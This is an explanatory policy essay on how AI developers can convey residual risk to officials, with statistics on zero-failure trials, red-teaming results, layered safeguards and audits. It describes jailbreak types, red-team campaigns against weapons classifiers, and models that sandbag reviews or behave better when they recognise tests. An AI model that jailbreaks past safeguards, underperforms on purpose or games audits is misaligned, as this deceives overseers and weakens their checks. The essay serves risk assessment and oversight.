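# How AI developers should explain remaining risk to senior government officials

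## What remaining risk is, and who has to be told about it

A company that builds an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model tests it for dangerous behaviour, adds protections against the dangers it finds, and sometimes limits who may use the model. Some risk still remains, which engineers call residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and for the most capable models that person may be a minister, a cabinet secretary or the head of an agency. These officials often have no technical training and depend on the developer to explain what could still go wrong.

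Suppose a company has ten minutes to brief a minister on a model it wants to release next week. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, including the software that hospitals and banks run on. The company has trained it to refuse to help attackers, and its representative tells the minister that the model is well protected, though no protection is perfect. The minister can let the release go ahead, ask for a delay, or have the hospitals and banks warned first. The representative's statement is true, but it doesn't help the minister choose between these options, because it would be equally true if one in three determined attackers got through or one in a million.

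### The basic terms

An assurance claim is a developer's statement, offered with evidence, that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. The representative's claim was a poor one because it gave no evidence and named no use. A better claim would be "Hospitals can use this model to sort incoming letters, because it misfiled 3 of 10,000 in a trial." The residual risk would then be those 3 in 10,000, or at least the part of it that the trial could measure.

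A safeguard is a measure that stops or detects harmful use or behaviour. One example is a classifier, a second program that reads every request and blocks those about making nerve gas. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's code for companies that build such models, also lists filtering the training data and initially giving access only to vetted users.

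A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as passing off a request for attack code as a school exercise. How much it matters depends partly on how many harmful tasks it unblocks. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range. For example, pasting the same paragraph in front of any request might get the model to help with both poisons and break-ins. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a few. For example, a certain wording might make the model point out flaws in one type of program but have no effect on other requests. The danger also depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. If the model's instructions are also in a library book, the uplift is close to zero. California's law on advanced models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), reflects this idea. Its definition of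 catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Some risks can arise without an attacker. One is hidden misbehaviour, in which a model does something its developer does not want and does not reveal it. For example, a model asked to check code for security holes might deliberately do weak work and present it as its best.

Developers look for both kinds of trouble by red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A company might, for example, pay fifty outsiders to attack its safeguards for two weeks. If they find nothing, how reassuring that is depends on their detection rate, the chance that a test finds a problem when there is one. The company can estimate this rate by planting weaknesses. If it plants ten and the outsiders find six, the rate is roughly 60% for weaknesses of that kind. The results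 go into a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known risks. The card might give two pages to the outsiders' work.

A safety case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the letter-sorting model, the argument would be that misfiled letters are rare and that a clerk catches most of them, with evidence for each step. The method entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper also describes how the method can fail through "paper safety", where the document is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the product. It criticises how AI researchers have borrowed the method, because they tend to argue that a model is safe since its developer found nothing wrong at release.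 Aircraft makers rely on engineering decisions made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of their case. AI developers will find that standard hard to meet, because they train behaviour into a model rather than design it part by part.

### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definition of risk from international safety standards, which combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The review covers risk management from planning to mitigation but leaves out communication to keep the scope manageable. It is hard to communicate risk well without also explaining how good the evidence is.

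Likelihood is how probable someone judges an event to be, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. The chance that a couple's next baby will be a girl is a little under one half, a figure based on birth records for many millions of babies. A person who has never heard of either of two village football clubs might also say "about half" when asked whether the home side will win, but that answer deserves much less confidence because it isn't based on any evidence about the teams. Ten minutes with the league table would change it, whereas further reading wouldn't change the estimate for the baby.

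Suppose two developers each put the chance that an outsider will find a universal jailbreak within three months at 5%. One had forty experienced people try to find one for two months, while the other ran an automated test over a weekend. An official who hears only "5%" will treat the two estimates alike, even though the sensible response to the second is to ask for more testing before deciding anything. Similarly, "We have low confidence that the model could help an attacker" might mean that such help is improbable or that the developer has done little to check. US intelligence agencies express likelihood with a fixed scale of probability words and grade confidence separately.

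Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. A single dry day doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, so checking calibration requires a long record of forecasts. Such a record is hard to build for AI risk because the claims that matter most concern rare events. If a developer releases five models a year and correctly estimates a 1% chance of a serious incident for each, it should expect an average of one incident every twenty years. Officials cannot wait that long to check the estimate, so they have to judge it by the evidence behind it.

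Developers often use a verbal probability, such as "unlikely" or "very low", instead of a number. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a delay would cost the country $50 million in lost use and would certainly prevent a possible attack that would do $10 billion of damage. On expected cost alone, the delay is worth it if the chance of the attack without it is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion). Many people would call both 0.1% and 2% "very low", but the delay is worth it only at 2%.

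### False reassurance and false alarm

An account of remaining risk can understate or overstate it. If an official is falsely reassured, the release goes ahead before the hospitals have repaired their software. After a false alarm, the official holds back a useful tool or makes an industry work to prevent a very unlikely harm, and people take the next warning less seriously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a similar point in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that if the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, the volume of reports can make it hard to spot the ones that call for action. The argument is reasonable, but the Forum's members have an interest in a narrow definition because they would have to write the reports.

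Commercial interest can lead a developer to understate risk or to overstate it. A developer has reason to reassure officials because delaying a release loses revenue and a worried department may not sign a contract. It also has reason to alarm them, because calling a model dangerously capable can appeal to investors, and a warning about a competitor's model may slow the competitor down. A developer may also list every conceivable hazard so that nobody can later accuse it of silence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the advocacy group ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI, reports that some British parliamentarians attributed technology executives' warnings to hype meant to attract investment. Others told the group that AI firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. Officials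 who know about both motives still cannot tell which one is shaping a given briefing, so they have good reason to ask for evidence that someone outside the company can check.

### The officials and their decisions

An official may have to allow or stop a model's release, buy the model for a department, let the armed forces use it, or warn an industry that criminals will soon have something like it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In the United States, President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, divides the work among several departments. The Treasury secretary must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and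 fixing software flaws. The secretary of homeland security must help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the class that the order is about. The NSA has specialists for such questions, but a Treasury secretary does not normally have a background in computer security.

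The fullest account of how much such people know, and how long they have, comes from a campaigner, García Martínez, who briefed more than 70 members of the British and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. He judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks. Members of the House of Commons each had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents, and a briefing lasted 45 minutes. Terms such as "jailbreaking" were likely to confuse listeners. One parliamentarian was sure that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. Listeners rarely objected aloud, so their politeness didn't show that they had understood or agreed. They wanted points they could repeat to colleagues and constituents in their own words.

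These are one advocate's impressions from asking legislators to support a campaign. The legislators had all agreed to a meeting, and one in three gave their support. Ministers have departments to advise them, but those departments may not have the right people. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the US government may lack the in-house capacity to evaluate the most advanced models quickly enough, and that without a shared understanding of risk it cannot tell a new danger from an old flaw in a stronger model. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) doubts that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models before release, has the resources to review everything it may be asked to, citing a recent three-month stretch in which six models came out. Both are opinion pieces, and neither measures capacity.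 An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), wanted the government bodies that receive safety information to have the technical competence to draw conclusions from it. It said governments would have to develop this competence, along with secure handling, legal authority and independence.

### How the account reaches them

Senior officials sometimes hear concerns about AI by telephone. In May 2026 the White House cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had called the president that morning, reportedly because he worried that voluntary review of models would turn into licensing. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that a call from Amazon's Andy Jassy about a jailbreak apparently helped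 bring about the government letter that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline in June. A call is quick, but nobody outside it can check what the caller claimed or how sure the caller was.

Officials can ask questions in meetings. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary briefings, in which a developer might share preliminary red-teaming results with an agency, from formal incident reports. It warns that companies will share less if a briefing can trigger a legal duty to report. Published documents, mainly system cards, are open to everyone, but they are so long that a minister will probably see only someone else's summary. Officials can specify what developers must include in legal filings. Three official texts set the terms in California, the EU and the United States as a whole.

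| | California: SB 53 | EU: code of practice | US: order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the risk summaries fall only on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies that sign | Developers that volunteer |
| At release | Public report that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Model Report to the EU's AI Office, with the reasons why the risk is acceptable | No duty; a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
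| Later | Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | No duty |
| After an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty |

California's law concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires developers to report a model that uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.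 Read literally, the ban covers exaggeration as well as understatement. The bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, as an analysis for the California State Assembly noted, so developers can choose how to express a risk.

Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its portal, and the public records law does not cover them. The office or the attorney general may pass incident reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. In Counsel Stack's copy of the text, the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries.

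Signing the EU code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, but the AI Act is binding, and following the code is a way to show compliance with it. Of the filings, the Model Report comes closest to what the minister with ten minutes needs. Samwald and colleagues ask for a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They also ask for a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The risk estimate may be entirely in words, as in one of their examples, a grid entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

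The American order does not require developers to tell the government anything. According to the Federal Register text, nothing in the section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The voluntary window is also shorter than the 90 days that Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed when the draft fell through in May.

None of the three places requires a developer to state a likelihood as a number. Existing filings go to specialist offices, where someone has to decide which sentence of a long document to send to the minister.

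## What test results allow a developer to claim

A minister will usually be told the result of a test, such as that the model made no errors in a trial, that hired outsiders could not get past its safeguards, or that an audit found no hidden misbehaviour. The minister may well give these results the same weight, because each amounts to "we looked and found nothing". How much a developer can claim from each result depends on how the test was done.

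### No failures in a trial

Suppose a hospital tries the letter-sorting model on 3,000 letters and it misfiles none. The true failure rate might be zero, but a model that misfiles one letter in 10,000 would probably also get through 3,000 without an error. To see which rates the trial makes implausible, call the failure rate p. The chance of filing one letter correctly is 1 − p. If the letters are independent of each other, the chance of filing n of them correctly in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

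(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a model handles 3,000 letters in a trial without a failure, the developer can use the rule of three to give 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the trial without a failure. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial was too small to show it.

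Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were claiming to have done a series of keyhole operations without a death. Drug-safety staff use it under regulatory requirements, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

To claim a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer has to combine the trial results with a prior, meaning a belief about how reliable such models are before seeing the trial. The 95% bound alone does not support that claim. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating the prior openly and warns that the bound, which is deliberately cautious, can lead to bad decisions when used in a later calculation. For example, if similar models misfile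 about 10 letters a day, a manager who relies on the bound and hires enough clerks to catch 1,000 will waste a lot of money.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, looked at eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 questions. The first row of the table is for a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

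| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this allows at a million uses | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 uses gets this clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | about 5,700 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically zero |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | practically zero |

Some critics conclude from figures like the 59% that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur disagrees, I think rightly.

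A model that produces harmful output once in 100 requests would have only a 0.5% chance of completing AdvBench without a failure, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. The test suites are far too small to provide such evidence against rare failures. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit and considers a model that could be either of two candidates, one of which fails half as often as the other. If both fail less than about once in 70,000 prompts, Kaur shows that even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the model is the safer one. Nobody has measured whether the most catastrophic failures are that rare.

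The number of trials an official should ask for also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe, failing once in 100 uses, or safe, failing half as often. If the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur calculates that telling the two apart takes about 900 trials without a failure. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 uses and the safe one half as often, it takes about 92,000.

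### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often break the first assumption by producing many prompts from one template. A model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest, so the extra prompts add little evidence. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 3,000 prompts therefore provides about as much evidence as 880 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 290.

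What a developer can claim also depends on what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That was the figure that mattered to users, because they receive individual responses.

A larger test can make up for repetitive prompts, but not for prompts that differ in kind from those the model receives in use. Suppose the hospital tested only typed letters, but a tenth of its real letters are handwritten and the model misfiles half of those. The true failure rate is 5%, and the test would not reveal it even if the model filed three million typed letters correctly. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled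 each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Because the real questions came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from attackers' requests.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. One model can be clearly better than another on the first measure without being clearly better on the second. Neither measure would cover handwritten letters, because they are not similar to anything in the test.

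*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* sets out two further questions that medical reviewers ask about a report of "zero events": how thoroughly did the researchers search for harm, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? Both questions also apply to AI trials. If the clerk who checked the hospital's trial notices only half of all misfiled letters, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. If the developer updates the model the following month, the old trial's results are for a model that the hospital no longer uses.

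### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a typical test has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a bad answer, rather than only recording whether it did. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in several thousand tries.

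These probabilities differ greatly between prompts, and the highest ones rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. The team fitted a line to the ten highest in a small sample and extended it. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, but the margin is wide for a minister, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The method underestimated the risk of the most dangerous prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt.

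Several 2026 papers try to measure rare failures more directly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that follows many partly written answers at once and repeatedly shifts computing effort to those that look most likely to end in failure. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for failures to turn up by chance. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model fails on one fixed input, and notes that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how frequent the failure is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers how to score such methods, given that underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can cause false alarms. These methods could make estimates of small failure rates much more trustworthy, but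 researchers still have to supply the inputs, and they might overlook some kinds, such as handwritten letters.

Reporting has lagged behind the methods. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged researchers to publish the statistical uncertainty of their results. A 2026 NIST draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, which a minister's adviser needs to calculate a bound.

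### Failed attempts to break the safeguards

The hospital's letters were a sample of the letters it receives, whereas red-teamers search for whatever will get through and change their approach after each refusal, as a real attacker would. If they find nothing, the developer has learned that people with a certain level of skill and certain tools searched for a certain time without success. The developer can't calculate from this how likely an attack is to succeed, because the attempts were not a random sample of the attacks the model will face.

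Red-teaming results can easily sound stronger than they are. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of a set of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find a single strategy that would get the model to answer eight questions about such weapons in detail. No strategy got all eight answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But one strategy, found after 30 hours, worked on more than five of the eight questions, and the researchers classed it as a high-risk vulnerability.

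*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary, reported the high-risk vulnerability and said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. But a footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition the red-teamers seem to have found one, since more than five out of eight is a majority. The summary doesn't mention that "universal" here meant all eight. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that advises policymakers, repeated the result as "zero universal jailbreaks", though it added that narrower ones had been found.

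A developer who applies the rule of three should count whole campaigns, each started afresh by a different person, rather than individual prompts. Kaur explains that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. There were far fewer than 198,000 campaigns, so the developer can't use the rule to claim that an attack has less than a 1 in 66,000 chance of success (3/198,000).

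The paper mainly uses the figures to compare systems. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system, so the discovery rate fell by nearly three quarters. But a single discovery is a weak basis for comparison. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 discoveries on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Red-teamers found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version. If the final system were no better than that version, 198,000 attempts would still yield one or none nearly half the time. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

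Tests of the intermediate version also showed that one group of testers can miss jailbreaks that another group finds. No participant in the bounty programme, which paid people for successful attacks, got the version to answer all eight questions in full. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The January result allows Anthropic to say that in about 1,700 hours, its red-teamers found one method that drew detailed answers to most of the eight weapons questions, but no single method that worked on all eight. The result doesn't rule out that such a method exists or that a better-equipped group could find it. The test didn't cover help with cyberattacks, so the result supports no claim about that risk. Anthropic wrote that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

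Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed a stronger way of finding jailbreaks the next month. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That was a different company's model, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but hours of failed attempts are weaker evidence once attackers have better tools.

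### From effort to risk

The effort needed to bypass safeguards is still worth measuring, because it lets officials compare models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But between two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

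*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000 for either model. It called this result "not a certificate of safety", since a skilled attacker could do better than its tools. The rankings are informative because FAR.AI used the same attacks and definition for every model. Comparing its estimates in dollars with Anthropic's in hours would mean little.

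To estimate risk from the effort needed to get past safeguards, a developer needs to know how many people would make that effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to do this. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many answers each red-teamer gets against the time spent. The developer then estimates how long a would-be attacker would take to cause harm without the model, with an unprotected model, and with the protected one, and combines those times with an estimate of how long such people are willing to keep trying.

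The conclusion depends on that last estimate. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours and one in ten would-be attackers would persist that long, the safeguards stop nine in ten. If half would persist, the safeguards stop only half. Red-teaming can produce the 100-hour figure, but experts have to judge what share would persist, because developers can't survey would-be attackers. The 100-hour figure may also fall once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, because other attackers then only have to copy it.

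### Repeated tries

Developers sometimes report a block rate, the share of harmful requests that their safeguards stop. Even when this rate is high, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If the block rate is 99% and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and above 99% after 500. Jones and colleagues apply the same calculation to a model in general use, but give each prompt its own probability of failure.

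The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. A 99% block rate could mean that any harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, in which case someone who repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or it could mean that 1% of requests always get through and the others never do. Repeating one randomly chosen request 100 times then still has only a 1% chance of success. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts succeed occasionally even though they usually fail, so repetition often helps somewhat. Attackers also learn from refusals, which improves their later attempts and can push the chance above 63%.

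Monitoring limits how many tries an attacker gets. If the developer bans an account after ten blocked requests, one account gives an attacker just under a 10% chance of success. Making 100 tries takes ten accounts, and opening them takes time and may attract attention. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the delay from bans separately. Their red-teamers would keep their accounts, but the developer would add the time they would have lost to bans to their recorded time. A second team would measure how long it takes to get a new account under the developer's identity checks. A developer that reports a block rate therefore also needs to report how many tries an attacker gets and what happens after a failed one.

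### Several safeguards together

Developers often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose there are three, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, gets past all of them. If they all fail on the same requests, the second and third add nothing and 1 in 10 gets through. Even a small overlap can greatly increase the failure rate. If 2% of requests get past all three for a shared reason, such as a language that none of them handles well, and the remaining failures are independent, about 1 in 50 gets through, which is twenty times the rate for full independence. Attackers will look for the requests that all three miss.

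Developers can measure how much the judgements of different safeguards overlap. Cunningham and colleagues did so with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They compared two ordinary classifiers, which read the conversation, with a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity. The probe agreed with a classifier less often than the two classifiers agreed with each other, and a probe and a classifier together blocked more attacks than two classifiers did. The team chose the best mix using the same data it used for the comparison, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice.

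The arrangement of safeguards also affects how many harmful requests get through. In Anthropic's January system, a probe screens everything and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger second check, so anything the probe misses never reaches that check. If two checks arranged this way each missed 10% independently, they would let through 19% of harmful requests (10%, plus a tenth of the other 90%). If both checks examined everything, they would let through 1%. The first arrangement can still work well if the first check is very sensitive, and it saves a great deal of computing. But an official told only that a system has "two layers of protection" cannot tell which figure is closer to its miss rate.

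### A clean audit

How far a clean audit should lower someone's suspicion of hidden misbehaviour depends on how likely the misbehaviour was beforehand and on the audit's detection rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two inputs. The following inputs are purely illustrative.

If 50 of 1,000 models (5%) secretly misbehave, an audit with a 60% detection rate catches 30 of them and misses 20. If the audit never flags a well-behaved model, the other 950 also pass. Of the 970 models that pass, 20 misbehave, or about 2.1%, so a clean audit cuts the risk by a little more than half.

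Now suppose that the models can recognise when they are in a test, as some evidence suggests current ones sometimes do, and behave better during it. If the detection rate falls to 30%, the audit catches 15 and misses 35. Of the 985 that pass, about 3.6% misbehave. The audit report would look the same in both cases. Different starting assumptions change the answer even more:

| Chance of misbehaviour before the audit | Left after a clean audit, 30% detection | 60% detection | 90% detection |
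|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

Developers should be just as careful when interpreting an alarm. If 50 of 1,000 models misbehave, an audit that catches 60% of them but also wrongly flags one in ten well-behaved models would raise 30 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A flagged model would then have only a 24% chance of being one that misbehaves.

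Nobody can yet measure either input well. Estimating the starting probability would require many similar models whose real conduct eventually became known. But developers train each model differently, and if a model hid its misbehaviour successfully, they would record it as well behaved. The starting probability is therefore a judgement, and reasonable experts could differ by a factor of ten or more.

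The detection rate is easier to study with planted cases, which here are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Kaur calls such a model a positive control and says that without a measured rate "a null result cannot be weighed at all". According to Kaur, developers routinely build reference models with known dangerous capabilities, but almost none report how often their tests detect those capabilities. Even a reported rate would be imprecise. If auditors find six out of ten planted cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. With the 5% starting figure, the risk left after a clean audit could be from 0.6% to 3.7%. Planted misbehaviour may also be cruder than misbehaviour that arises during ordinary training, and a model that recognises tests could make the measured rate too high.

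Further audits help only if they have different weaknesses. Two independent audits with 60% detection rates would bring the 5% down to about 0.8%. If the second audit misses everything that the first missed, the probability stays at 2.1%, where the first audit left it. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is in a test, every test it recognises has the same weakness, and adding more of them achieves little. A second audit is likely to add more if it examines something different, such as records of the model's ordinary work.

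## Experiments on how people read probabilities, and how officials do

A developer can claim exactly what its tests support and still mislead a minister, who may misread the words or figures it uses to describe the risk. For decades, psychologists have studied how people interpret such descriptions, mostly with students and other members of the public. A few have studied military officers, civil servants and elected politicians, who are more like the officials a developer has to brief.

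### Words and numbers

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, attaches a number to each of its probability terms. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "likely" means a chance above 66%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one of these studies the average answer was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely". These averages were only 10 points apart, although the official meanings are at least 33 points apart and two thirds of the readers could look them up.

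The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* draws on the same research. It reports that readers interpret high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher, and that giving them a table of official meanings helps only slightly.

Part of the trouble may be that the ranges in the climate panel's scale overlap, so a 95% chance counts as both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle's team at the University of Melbourne tested the scale that US intelligence agencies use, which has no overlaps. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed each person eight sentences from American intelligence reports. For each sentence, people gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The other groups could also see the official ranges,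 either in a linked table, in a note that appeared when they held the mouse over the term, or in brackets right after it.

The researchers then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%. The ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

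| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap with it | Best estimates that fell inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

The table of meanings did so little because only 47% of people ever opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. A busy minister is probably no more likely to look up a definition of "very low" in the appendix of a system card. Printing the range in brackets beside the term worked much better, but nearly one in five best estimates still fell outside that range.

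Readers also disagreed more about negative terms than about positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for AI developers, who mostly describe harms they expect not to happen and so rely on the terms people read least consistently.

An official who has learned one scale can still misread another. "Likely" covers 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100% for the climate panel and 60 to 90% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. On the American scale it covers 55 to 80%. If a developer uses the word without a number, the official cannot tell which of these ranges the developer means, if any.

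None of these scales is much use for rare disasters, so developers need to give numbers instead. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. A minister who reads it can't know whether the risk is above the 0.5% at which the $50 million delay became worthwhile.

### Formats for small risks

The way a probability is written can also affect how risky something seems. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate how risky various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They apparently gave more weight to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

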